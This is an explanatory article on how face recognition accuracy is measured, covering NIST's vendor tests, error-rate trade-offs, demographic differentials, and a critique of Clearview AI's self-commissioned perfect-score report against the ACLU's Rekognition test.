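# Vendor-run accuracy tests and government benchmarks of biometric systems, and what they teach about testing frontier AI models

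## What does an accuracy figure for a biometric system measure?

Biometric systems recognize people by physical or behavioral traits, such as a face, fingerprint, iris or voice. People use them to unlock phones, check travelers against their passports and identify people in police photographs. The companies that sell these systems usually advertise an accuracy figure, often from a vendor-run test, meaning one that the seller designs, pays for or controls the publication of. Many of these companies also send their face recognition software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that runs it on images the developers never see and publishes each company's results under its name. NIST long called this program the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023, according to Biometric Update's trade-press explainer *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial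 recognition algorithms?*, NIST split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers matching, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers related tasks such as estimating age and detecting spoofs. A similar choice between the seller's test and an outsider's now arises for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Vendor-run tests and government benchmarks can both produce a figure like "99.5% accurate". That figure means little unless the reader knows which task the software performed, at what setting, and on whose pictures.

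### Matching and the threshold

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. In verification, or 1:1, a person makes a claim ("I am the holder of this passport") and the system compares one new image with one stored image. In identification, or 1:N, the system searches a database of N images, the gallery, for the person in one image, the probe, without any claim about who that person is. A comparison is mated if both images show the same person, and a search is mated if the person in the probe is also in the gallery. Otherwise, the comparison or search is non-mated.

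A biometric system declares a match when the score is at or above a threshold, which someone has to choose. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides about the agency's own results, warns against reading scores as probabilities. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. One developer's scores may run from 0 to 1, another's from 0 to 100 and a third's from 300 to 10,000, and the right threshold often changes from one version of a product to the next.

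### The four error rates

Testers take their definitions from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), a standard that two international standards bodies publish jointly. Verification has two error rates, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR). At a threshold T:

- FMR(T) = non-mated comparisons that score T or higher ÷ all non-mated comparisons
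- FNMR(T) = mated comparisons that score below T ÷ all mated comparisons

A database search has a corresponding pair, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR). Here the unit is the whole search, and the size of the gallery matters:

- FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone at T or higher ÷ all non-mated searches
- FNIR(N, T) = mated searches that fail to return the right person at T or higher ÷ all mated searches

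Some testers also count a miss when the right person appears too far down the list of candidates.

Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, because a higher threshold can only turn matches into non-matches, for mated and non-mated pairs alike. Suppose five mated pairs score 55, 70, 82, 90 and 95, and five non-mated pairs score 5, 12, 30, 48 and 60. With the threshold at 50, every mated pair matches, but so does the non-mated pair at 60, so the FNMR is zero and the FMR is 20%. With the threshold at 65, that non-mated pair no longer matches, but neither does the mated pair at 55, so the FNMR is 20% and the FMR is zero. No threshold gets all ten right. To lower both rates together, the developer needs better software or the operator needs better pictures.

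Anyone can reach a false non-match rate (FNMR) of zero by setting the threshold so low that everything matches, so ISO/IEC require testers to quote the FNMR together with the false match rate (FMR) at the same threshold. NIST fixes one rate and reports the other. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says that in spring 2023 NIST was reporting FNMR at an FMR of one in 100,000 or one in a million, and the false negative identification rate at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%.

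Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of errors. A false non-match at an office door means an employee has to try again. But when someone who was refused a visa applies again under a new name, the same error lets that person into the country. NIST points out that a false positive in live surveillance can lead staff to throw an innocent person out of a sports arena, or worse.

Police have historically searched without a threshold. Their systems return a fixed number of the most similar faces for a human to review, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. Every search for someone outside the gallery therefore returns wrong candidates, so FPIR is not a useful measure. A test that searches only for people known to be in the gallery can measure misses but not false alarms, so ISO/IEC require identification tests to include people who are not in the database.

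### One matcher, several accuracy figures

A matcher with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and an FNMR of 0.5% at the same threshold is right on 99.5% of mated pairs and 99.999% of non-mated pairs. In a test of 100,000 pairs, half of each kind, the expected errors are 250 false non-matches and 0.5 false matches, which gives an accuracy of 99.75%.

The test set can be even more lopsided. If 1,000 people each supply one probe and one stored image, comparing every probe with every stored image gives 1,000 mated pairs and 999,000 non-mated ones. The matcher makes about 15 errors in these million comparisons, so its seller could truthfully call it 99.9985% accurate. But a program that always answered "different people" would score 99.9% on the same set. A single accuracy percentage depends heavily on the proportions of mated and non-mated pairs, which the tester chooses.

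Now use the same matcher to search a gallery of a million people. If one treats the million comparisons as independent, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, a search for someone who isn't there yields on average 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 false matches. The chance of at least one is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N = 1 − (0.99999)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

So nearly every such search returns somebody. When the person is in the gallery, the system finds them 99.5% of the time, but it also returns about ten strangers. To bring the FPIR down to 0.3%, the operator would need an FMR of roughly 3 in a billion, more than three thousand times stricter. The FNMR would then rise above 0.5%.

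The formula is only a first approximation, and ISO/IEC allow testers to use it only after checking it against error rates observed in actual searches. One reason is that some software builds an index of the gallery and searches only the promising parts, instead of making N separate comparisons. NIST notes that the false positive rate of such algorithms can stay flat as the gallery grows. But a larger gallery also contains more lookalikes, which can push the right person off the candidate list, so misses become more common.

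Error rates also vary from person to person. Biometric researchers use the term "goats" for people whom systems often fail to recognize, "lambs" for people whose stored images produce more than their share of false matches, and "wolves" for people whose probes tend to match other people. Lambs and wolves leave the average at ten false matches per search but make the number vary much more, so some searches return many false matches and others none.

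Error rates can also differ between groups of people, a gap called a demographic differential. NIST compared photographs of different people using one algorithm at a single threshold. Among men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, about 1 pair in 16,000 falsely matched, compared with about 1 in 72 among women over 65 born in Nigeria. The photographs were good-quality portraits, so bad photography does not explain the gap.

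Small differences of this kind have a larger effect as the gallery grows. In a toy example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between women and men. About 20% of non-mated searches for women then produce a false alarm, compared with 0.8% of those for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

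The FMR therefore depends on which non-mated pairs are tested. Most random pairs of people differ in age, sex or ancestry, which makes them easy to tell apart. NIST advises pairing people who are alike in these respects, which makes the test more demanding and the FMR higher. Two testers who choose pairs differently could honestly report very different FMRs for the same software at the same threshold.

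### What a perfect score can support

When a test finds no errors in n independent trials, one can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

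Three hundred trials without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%. Ten thousand non-mated trials without a false match would support a claim that the FMR is at most 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the FMR of the matcher above. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such trials. For the trials to be fully independent, each would need a different pair of people, or 600,000 people in total.

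The rule also applies outside biometrics. The reading list in a talk by NIST (2015) includes a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, on how to interpret a study with zero bad outcomes, and Mansfield and Wayman's *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* (2002), an early guide for biometric testers.

The companion rule of 30 applies when errors do occur. A tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate lies within 30% of the observed rate. That takes 6,000 mated comparisons for an FNMR of 0.5%, which is manageable, but three million non-mated comparisons for an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

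In practice, testers reach such numbers by comparing everyone with everyone else. A thousand people yield 499,500 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 999 of them and a single wolf can account for many of the errors. ISO/IEC warn that both rules overstate the confidence a biometric test deserves, and that the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons. Beyond some point, a bigger test also stops helping, because errors from an unrepresentative crowd or setting outweigh errors from a small sample. For example, three million comparisons of office workers under good lighting are weak evidence of how a system will perform with a street camera at night.

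### Technology, scenario and operational tests

ISO/IEC distinguish three types of test according to how much of the real system takes part.

A technology test runs algorithms on a stored collection of images. Because the images stay the same, testers can repeat the test exactly and compare hundreds of algorithms on equal terms. The standard requires sequestered data, meaning data the developers have not seen. NIST's face recognition program is the best-known example of a technology test. Developers also run tests on stored images, often to choose which threshold to recommend to customers.

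A scenario test puts a complete system, camera included, in a mock-up of the place where it will work, and sends volunteers through it. This brings in errors that stored images leave out. If the camera fails to get a usable picture, there is nothing to compare and the person is turned away anyway. For a system that allows one attempt, the share of genuine users it rejects, the false reject rate, is

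FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR),

where FTAR, the failure-to-acquire rate, is the share of attempts that produce no usable image. If the camera fails 2% of the time, the matcher with an FNMR of 0.5% wrongly rejects about 2.5% of genuine users, five times as many as its FNMR suggests.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs such tests at its Maryland Test Facility. At the department's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 575 volunteers walked past cameras in groups of two and four while bystanders passed alongside. The department combined four camera systems with ten matching algorithms. For groups of two, the best system identified 97.4% of people, the median 93% and the worst 64.4%. About 97% of the errors came from the cameras and 3% from the matching algorithms.

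An operational test measures a live deployment with its real users. It comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it is the hardest type to do well. The tester can't control the setting or the people, can't repeat the conditions, and often doesn't know who the people in front of the camera really are, so an impostor may get through a gate without anyone recording an error. ISO/IEC (2007) noted in another part of the same series of standards that most biometric tests are of the other two types.

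Vendors and their customers run most operational tests and often keep the results private. Government auditors run a few. When the Bipartisan Policy Center surveyed the field, no independent body was running such tests across a range of deployments and publishing the results. By then, police had wrongly arrested three Black men, Nijeer Parks, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, in investigations that used face recognition. The Center concluded that too little operational data was public to tell whether these arrests were anomalies.

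None of the three types, as the ISO/IEC standard defines them, covers deliberate attempts to trick the system, for instance by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. Separate software handles presentation attack detection (PAD), also known as liveness detection, and has its own error rates. An FMR of 1 in 100,000 is the chance that a stranger matches by accident, and a fraudster with a good mask may succeed far more often.

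## How does NIST test face recognition algorithms?

A developer who enters NIST's program sends the agency compiled software. NIST staff run it on photographs that US authorities took of visa applicants, travelers and arrested people, then publish the error rates. The tests are meant to help federal agencies and police decide where and how to use face recognition, according to NIST's overview of its face projects. Entry is free and open to developers anywhere, according to *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of slides by Patrick Grother, one of the NIST scientists behind the tests.

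### From FERET to a standing test

The US government began testing face recognition in the 1990s under FERET, a research program that paid for new algorithms and collected a database of faces to test them on. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that in 1993 the only algorithm tested failed to match 79 of every 100 pairs of photos of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in every 1,000 pairs of different people. By 1997 the figure was 54 in 100.

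DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran that early work, and NIST continued it with the Face Recognition Vendor Test. *Introduction to NIST FRVT*, a page by the face recognition company Paravision, dates the program to 2000, while Jackson calls the 2002 round the first. In 2002 the algorithms still missed 20% of genuine pairs on average, again at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

NIST's next big change was to the pictures it used. In a 2010 round described in its *MBE-STILL Report*, it tested software from seven companies and three universities on one laboratory collection and two operational ones, of visa photographs and police mugshots. The pictures showed nearly 4 million people, which made this the largest public test of face recognition up to then.

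These rounds were separate events, so a company that missed one had to wait for the next. In February 2017, NIST opened a verification test that accepts software at any time, according to Neurotechnology (2023), a biometrics company that takes part. The first report followed in June 2017, and by April 2019 NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was in its fifteenth edition.

According to *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a program page that NIST has kept updating, the 2023 split into FRTE and FATE did not change any of the procedures developers follow to take part. FRTE now has separate tests for verification, database search, telling twins apart and recognizing people in video.

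### One submission, step by step

NIST's instructions use a made-up developer, Acme, to show how to name a file. A submission from Acme can also illustrate the steps of the verification test.

Acme first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). One signer must have the authority to commit the company, and the other must know the software in detail. Acme mails the paper original with both signers' business cards attached. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) also requires Acme to write from a company email address and have a "non-trivial web presence". By signing, Acme accepts that NIST will publish the results under Acme's name. Acme can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software. NIST agrees to protect the software as a trade secret,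 use it only for the test, and give it to nobody else without written permission.

Acme may send NIST a prototype, as long as it runs stably, so NIST's tables may include results for software that no customer can buy.

Next, Acme packs its algorithm into a library, a file of compiled code that other programs can call. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) sets out the functions this library must contain. One loads the settings, another turns one or more photographs into a template, and a third takes two templates and returns a similarity score. Acme decides what goes into the template. NIST's own program calls the functions, stores the templates and collects the scores. This is a black-box test because NIST has no access to the source code or the training data.

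Two details of the interface affect the error rates. If Acme's software finds no face in a picture, it must still return a template, even an empty one, and NIST compares that template like any other. Acme therefore can't lower its false non-match rate by declining the hard pictures. If a picture shows several people, the software may return a template for each of them. NIST compares every face in one picture with every face in the other and keeps the highest score, so a stranger in the background makes a false match more likely.

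Acme encrypts the library and signs it with a digital key whose fingerprint it wrote on the agreement. NIST rejects anything signed with another key. After the change of name, NIST kept this rule and the validation step that follows for its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

From here on, each step has to succeed before the next one starts:

1. Validation. Acme has already run its software on a small set of images from NIST and sent in the output. NIST runs the same images and checks that the templates and scores are identical. This shows only that the software works the same way on NIST's computers as on Acme's. If it doesn't, Acme can fix the library or ask NIST to go ahead anyway.
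2. Timing. On one processor core, the software may take 1.5 seconds to make a template from a picture of 640 by 480 pixels and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two templates. These limits apply to the median, so a few slow cases do no harm.
3. Full evaluation. NIST runs the software on its sequestered image sets, with no network access.
4. Report. NIST computes the error rates, along with speed, memory use and template size.
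5. Publication. NIST posts the results online.

If the software is too slow or crashes, NIST stops the test, emails Acme what it knows and asks for a new version. It posts no accuracy figures in that case, though it reserves the right to announce that a submission was too slow to finish.

The time limits matter because measuring low error rates takes many comparisons. By the rule of 30, measuring a false match rate of one in a million requires 30 million non-mated comparisons. For one algorithm and one set of images, one core finishes these in 50 minutes at 0.1 milliseconds each, but could take almost 42 hours at the 5 milliseconds that NIST allowed until March 2021.

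NIST regenerates the whole report each time a new algorithm finishes, so Acme's results stay listed alongside those of later competitors. Acme may submit another version after four months. NIST treats a developer's two latest algorithms as current and normally runs only those on new image sets, so the tables omit many older ones. In March 2023, according to Neurotechnology, the program had tested 728 verification algorithms from 267 companies, but the results table covered 396. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an old algorithm may outperform its successors and still be missing from the main page.

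### Why NIST gives out no training images

NIST gives developers no pictures for training, though they often ask for samples. It also forbids the software to adapt to anything it processes during the test. Grother and colleagues justify both rules by pointing to how customers use face recognition. A developer trains a model over days or weeks on pictures it has gathered itself, then ships it. Customers "almost always" run the model as delivered, without training it further on their own photographs, until the next upgrade. NIST wants to test the software as customers use it.

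The ban on adapting also keeps the test repeatable. In a search test the software handles millions of faces. If it could learn from them, its accuracy would depend on how many pictures it had already seen and in what order, and two algorithms would no longer face the same task. (This is an inference. The FAQ gives only the argument from customers' practice.)

Developers know roughly what to expect. Visa photographs follow a published international standard, and public collections contain samples of mugshots and press photographs. But developers don't have the test pictures themselves. In AFCEA's interview *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*, Grother describes these as "sort of hidden away" from developers and everybody else.

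NIST has at other times released data to help improve the technology. In 2005 it launched the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, asking companies and universities to improve performance tenfold, and released many images so that more of them could take part. Developers can train on released images for years, which makes those images a poor test of accuracy afterwards. NIST measures accuracy separately, on images it never releases.

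If a buyer does tune the software to its own cameras or population, NIST's figures apply only to the untuned version, and the tuned one may do better or worse.

### The photographs

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page on which the company comments on its own results, summarizes the main image sets for verification:

| Set | People | How the pictures came about | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
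| Visa | Over 100,000, of all ages, from more than 100 countries | Visa applications, some taken live and some scanned from paper | High, frontal pose |
| Mugshot | Over 1 million adults in the United States | Police photographs in a controlled setting | High, frontal pose |
| Border | Over 1 million travelers aged 12 or above, from more than 100 countries | An operator points a webcam at the traveler | Mixed: tilted heads, strong light from behind, cropped faces |
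| Kiosk | Cooperating people | An unattended machine takes the picture | Lower: faces tilted down or cropped, other people in the background |

In a typical mugshot the eyes are 105 pixels apart. In the border pictures the average is 38.

The search test needs a much larger gallery. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka used 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), and Grother's 2026 slides show results for a mugshot gallery of 12 million. NIST also searches webcam pictures against mugshots, and border pictures against visa photographs.

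Government staff and machines took these pictures during ordinary work, not for NIST's tests, and that is their main strength as test material. But the pictures reflect who applies for US visas, crosses the US border or is arrested in the US, so countries and age groups don't appear in proportion to their real populations.

Another drawback of using administrative records is that they contain mistakes. NIST did not watch the photographs being taken, so it relies on the records to identify the people in them. In a search test with a gallery of about 350,000 people, roughly 0.2% have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, because of a typing error or because the person changed the entry.

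Mistakes about identity matter more. If two photographs under one name actually show two people, good software gives the pair a low score and NIST counts a miss. Suppose such errors affect a share e of the mated pairs. Then

measured FNMR ≈ true FNMR + e.

If one pair in a thousand carried the wrong name, an algorithm with an actual false non-match rate of 0.05% would appear to have a rate of 0.15%. Such labeling errors have noticeably inflated NIST's measurements. The July edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that measured false non-match rates fell substantially when the agency replaced its mugshot collection in mid-2019 with one that had much better identity labels.

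The opposite mistake is filing one person under two identities. When the software correctly matches the two pictures, NIST counts a false positive. Grother names this as one cause of the high scores among supposedly non-mated searches of the 12 million mugshots. Twins and other siblings also cause high scores, but those matches are the software's errors.

NIST scores every algorithm against the same labels, so labeling errors distort the ranking less than they distort the measured error rates. But the best algorithms now miss so few people that bad labels may account for a good part of their remaining misses.

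### Reading one row of the results

NIST's verification table has a row for each algorithm and a column for each kind of comparison. Each column gives the false non-match rate at a fixed false match rate. Here is the row for the algorithm neurotechnology-021 on October 19, 2026, next to the best and median results among the developers in the table. Neurotechnology selected and published this comparison, but the figures are NIST's, and the company included the columns in which it trails.

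| Comparison | FMR fixed at | FNMR, Neurotechnology | FNMR, best | FNMR, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, head turned 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
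| Border with kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The third line gives the results of comparing travelers' border pictures with their own visa photographs. Of 10,000 travelers, this algorithm fails to recognize 19 at a threshold where one in a million pairs of pictures of different people matches. The best algorithm fails on 14 and the median one on 78. In 2002 the average algorithm would have failed on about 2,000, even at a threshold that allowed a thousand times as many false matches, though that test used different pictures.

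In the last line, the same software has a miss rate twenty times as high, 378 in 10,000, even with a looser threshold. The difference comes from the pictures, which a machine took with nobody there to ask the traveler to look up.

The ranking of developers also changes from column to column, so a company that quotes a single rank has picked one of several. This algorithm is almost level with the leader on ordinary mugshots but misses four times as many people as the leader does on turned heads. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that Entrust's software ranked 178th for matching visa with border pictures, 146th for border with border and 131st for border with kiosk in the results of January 23, 2026.

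The non-mated pairs behind the fixed FMR are always of the same sex, by Neurotechnology's account, though not necessarily alike in age or origin.

For database searches, NIST publishes two kinds of accuracy table. The first, for police investigations, which use no threshold, shows how often the right person is not ranked first. The second, for automatic uses such as boarding gates, where nobody checks the candidates, shows how often the search misses the right person at a high threshold. By default, NIST lists each developer's most accurate algorithm. Other tables cover speed, memory and differences between demographic groups.

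To show how much a good search algorithm can now do, Grother tried the search on himself. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with photographs from other years. With 15 algorithms from about 2023, the hardest photograph that reliably ranked him first showed his head turned 60 degrees. With ten algorithms in 2026, he ranked first even in full profile, at 90 degrees. A few photographs still failed, and for one of them only a single Chinese algorithm found him, in 15th place. One man's photographs prove little about error rates, but the failures fit Grother's list of what remains difficult: very poor pictures, long gaps in time, children and injured faces.

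Bad pictures can also produce false matches. Grother shows that pictures of only 32 by 24 pixels can get high similarity scores when compared with pictures of other people, and that the false match and false non-match rates both rise as the head turns away from the camera.

### Differences between groups, in 2019 and in 2026

A false match rate of one in a million is an average over everyone in the test. NIST's Interagency Report 8280, published in December 2019, measured how far the error rates of individual groups depart from such averages. NIST tested nearly 200 verification and search algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, drawn from four collections. The agency used one threshold per algorithm for everybody and computed error rates separately by sex, age, and race or country of birth. A single threshold is realistic because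 a system in use usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in front of it.

Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data plays a part, though the study did not set out to find causes.

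The gaps were still there in 2026. Grother's slides include a chart for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with the threshold set for a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. It covers men aged 20 to 35. When both men in a non-mated pair came from the same country, the false match rates were:

- Poland: 1 in 24,000
- India: 1 in 3,700
- Mexico: 1 in 2,600
- Vietnam: 1 in 1,600
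- Ghana: 1 in 1,550

Two Ghanaian men were about fifteen times as likely to match falsely as two Polish men. When one man came from Ghana and the other from Poland, the false match rate was one in a million or lower. The nominal rate is fairly close to the measured rate for the Polish pairs but far off for the other four.

To compare algorithms, NIST reduces such a list to a single number. One of its two measures divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For the five countries above, the result is 2.3. This is much smaller than the factor of fifteen because it compares the worst group with a typical one, not with the best.

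NIST runs a separate test for search, with a gallery of 727,975 border pictures of 349,746 adults, and 858,098 probes from application offices. It groups people by sex and by four regions of birth. The records don't contain ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth instead, and it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. NIST's notes on the results, updated in December 2025, describe one case in which East Asian women had a false positive rate about 200 times that of Eastern European women. In another case, West African women had about 19 times the European rate. In a third, the rate was no more than three times the European one.

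The makeup of the gallery affects these gaps, since a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches are rare and occur mostly within a group, dividing the search rates by these numbers gives a rough rate per comparison. The factor of 200 then shrinks to about 60 and the factor of 19 grows to about 50, so the two gaps are similar in size. NIST warns that the search figures don't carry over to other galleries and recommends using the verification results for the underlying rates.

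The case with a factor of three matters as much as the one with 200, because it shows that a large gap is not built into the technology. But the gap has persisted despite considerable general progress. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported new leaders in the verification table and the same kind of differences between groups.

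### The program in late 2026

By October 2026, NIST's verification table listed 451 developers with one algorithm each. As of March 2023, only 267 companies had ever taken part. Newcomers can still rise quickly. In September 2026, TrueSight Laboratories, an American developer that the trade press called a mystery, placed high in the search results soon after a strong first entry in verification, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026).

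NIST sometimes pauses its ongoing tests. In the summer of 2025 it stopped accepting new software for FRTE, FATE and its iris recognition test until September 8, while it upgraded its computers and brought in new image sets (*NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, Biometric Update, 2025). New images help keep the test fair, because developers learn something about the old ones from each published result. They also make results harder to compare over time, as the new mugshots did in 2019, because a change in an error rate may come from the images. The program also depends on yearly funding from Congress. During a lapse, NIST's program page carried a notice that the agency was not updating most of its website.

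In October 2026 NIST tightened entry to the search test by requiring new participants to first reach a minimum accuracy in verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). The search volume of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (September 2019) already required developers to show "high accuracy" in verification first. The rule probably saves computing time, since a search test with millions of faces takes far more computation than a verification test. It also loses little information, because a matcher that does badly in verification has no prospect of doing well in a search that large.

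## How do vendors test their own products, and what do those tests leave out?

When NIST tests a face recognition algorithm, it picks the photographs, fixes one error rate, reports the other and publishes the result. A company that tests its own product makes these choices itself or shares them with a tester it brings in, and it can usually keep a bad result private. How much a buyer can learn from such a test depends on who made each choice.

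### Clearview's perfect score

Clearview AI has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media. Police search them for the faces of people they want to identify. Around the start of 2020, the company was telling police forces that an independent panel had rated its software 100% accurate. BuzzFeed News reporters Haskins and Mac used a public records request to obtain a sales pitch to the North Miami police that contained the panel's report.

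The panel members were Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of the State of New York; Nicholas Cassimatis, who had led Samsung's AI research in North America; and Aaron Renn, who wrote on cities for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Their *Clearview AI Accuracy Test Report* (2019) describes a simple procedure using public photographs of 834 legislators: all 535 members of Congress, 119 members of the California legislature and 180 from Texas. A program submitted each photograph to Clearview, which searched its whole database of 2.8 billion images. The panel then judged whether the top two results for each person showed that person, checking the web page a picture came from if necessary. They found no wrong matches and concluded that the software was 100% accurate and that its accuracy was "consistent across all racial & demographic groups".

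The panel wrote that it had followed the basic method of a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization that opposes police use of face recognition. An ACLU lawyer reported that test in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). The ACLU used Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sells through its cloud business, AWS. It built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress, for a total of $12.33. Rekognition returned a match for 28 members, and the ACLU counted all 28 as false.

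The two tests look alike because both searched for politicians, but they measured opposite errors.

| | ACLU, 2018 | Clearview's panel, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 535 | 834 |
| Gallery | 25,000 arrest photographs | 2.8 billion images from the internet |
| Was the person in the gallery? | Assumed not | Apparently yes |
| Threshold | 80%, Amazon's default | 99.6%, fixed by Clearview |
| Error the test could detect | Naming a stranger when the right person is absent | Failing to rank the right person on top |
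| Errors found | 28 | 0 |

The ACLU assumed that no member of Congress was among the people in the arrest photographs, so it treated its searches as non-mated and every match as an error. The test therefore measured the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which was 28 ÷ 535, or 5.2%. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* called this a false match rate, but the false match rate (FMR) is the share of individual picture comparisons that produce a false match, and it is far lower. If one treats the 25,000 comparisons in each search as independent, an FPIR of 5.2% corresponds to an FMR of about 1 in 470,000. The ACLU's assumption is reasonable but not certain, since Clearview's search found arrest photographs of one Texas legislator who, the panel noted, really had been arrested.

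According to the ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn't Make Your Face Surveillance Product...*, a reply from early 2020, Clearview said that its database contained pictures of the legislators. The searches were therefore mated, meaning that the panel measured whether the software could find people who were in the database. Legislators are easy to find because the internet holds many clear portraits of them. The database may have held the same photographs that the panel submitted, and Lippman and colleagues do not mention removing them. Because the reviewers looked only at the top two results, a stranger in third place would not have counted as an error.

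The panel's test included no searches for people known to be absent from the gallery, so it gives no estimate of how often Clearview names a stranger, which is the harder error to avoid with such a large gallery. At the ACLU's implied FMR of 1 in 470,000, a search of 2.8 billion images would return about 6,000 false matches. For an FPIR of even 5%, Clearview would need an FMR of about 1 in 55 billion, again treating the comparisons as independent. Its 99.6% cutoff may achieve that, but nobody can tell from the number because different vendors' scores are on different scales.

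The ACLU's test was one-sided too. It included nobody who was in the gallery, so it couldn't measure how many people Rekognition would miss. It also used a lenient threshold. Lippman and colleagues write that Amazon advises police to use 95%, while AWS's machine learning blog gave the figure as 99%. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches, perhaps none, and more misses. Snow responds to this kind of objection by saying that the ACLU used the settings Amazon supplies. The test therefore shows what a careless police department might get, which is worth knowing, but not the best Rekognition can do.

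Snow also reported that nearly 40% of the false matches (11 of 28) were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to match falsely, 11 or more of the 28 would have been people of color about 1.5% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a gap, but the software may not account for all of it, because the racial makeup of the gallery also matters. Snow does not break the gallery's 25,000 arrest photographs down by race.

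### What 834 correct searches can support

By the rule of three, no errors in 834 searches means that the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ 834, or 0.36%. That is a respectable result for well-photographed public figures, but it applies only to the error the panel measured. The test included no searches in which the person was absent, so the rule gives no limit on the rate of false alarms in such searches.

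The claim about racial and demographic groups is much weaker. Lippman and colleagues do not say how many of the 834 legislators belonged to any group. If one group had 60 members, finding no errors in 60 searches would be compatible with an error rate of up to 5%. Even if the software failed on 2% of that group and 0.1% of another group of 60, a twentyfold gap, there would be about a 28% chance of seeing no errors in either group.

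The panel also looked for gaps between demographic groups where they tend to be smallest. NIST's 2019 study found much wider gaps in false positives than in false negatives. A test made up only of mated searches, in which the person being searched for is in the database, reveals almost nothing about false positives, which can lead police to an innocent person.

### The argument over the panel

Snow told Haskins and Mac that the report was "absurd on many levels". His main objection was that police often search for people who aren't in the database, and the test didn't cover those searches. He added that officers rarely have a clean headshot of a suspect, and that Clearview should submit to independent testing in realistic conditions.

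Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the company had run the same photographs as the ACLU against a database over 100,000 times larger, and had scored 100% at this "higher level of difficulty". He is partly right. A larger database does make it harder to rank the right person in the top two places, which Clearview's software did every time. But a database with many pictures of each legislator also offers more chances to find a good match. Its size also doesn't answer Snow's question, which was about people who aren't in the database.

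Haskins and Mac also spoke to two outside critics. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said that the ACLU's method could expose a flaw in a product but not establish the product's accuracy, and that 834 legislators do not represent all ethnicities. Ton-That disagreed and said the test had covered every demographic group in the general population. Adam Harvey, who researches face recognition and privacy, said that the report gave too little information to check its claim, and that none of the panelists seemed to have worked on face recognition before.

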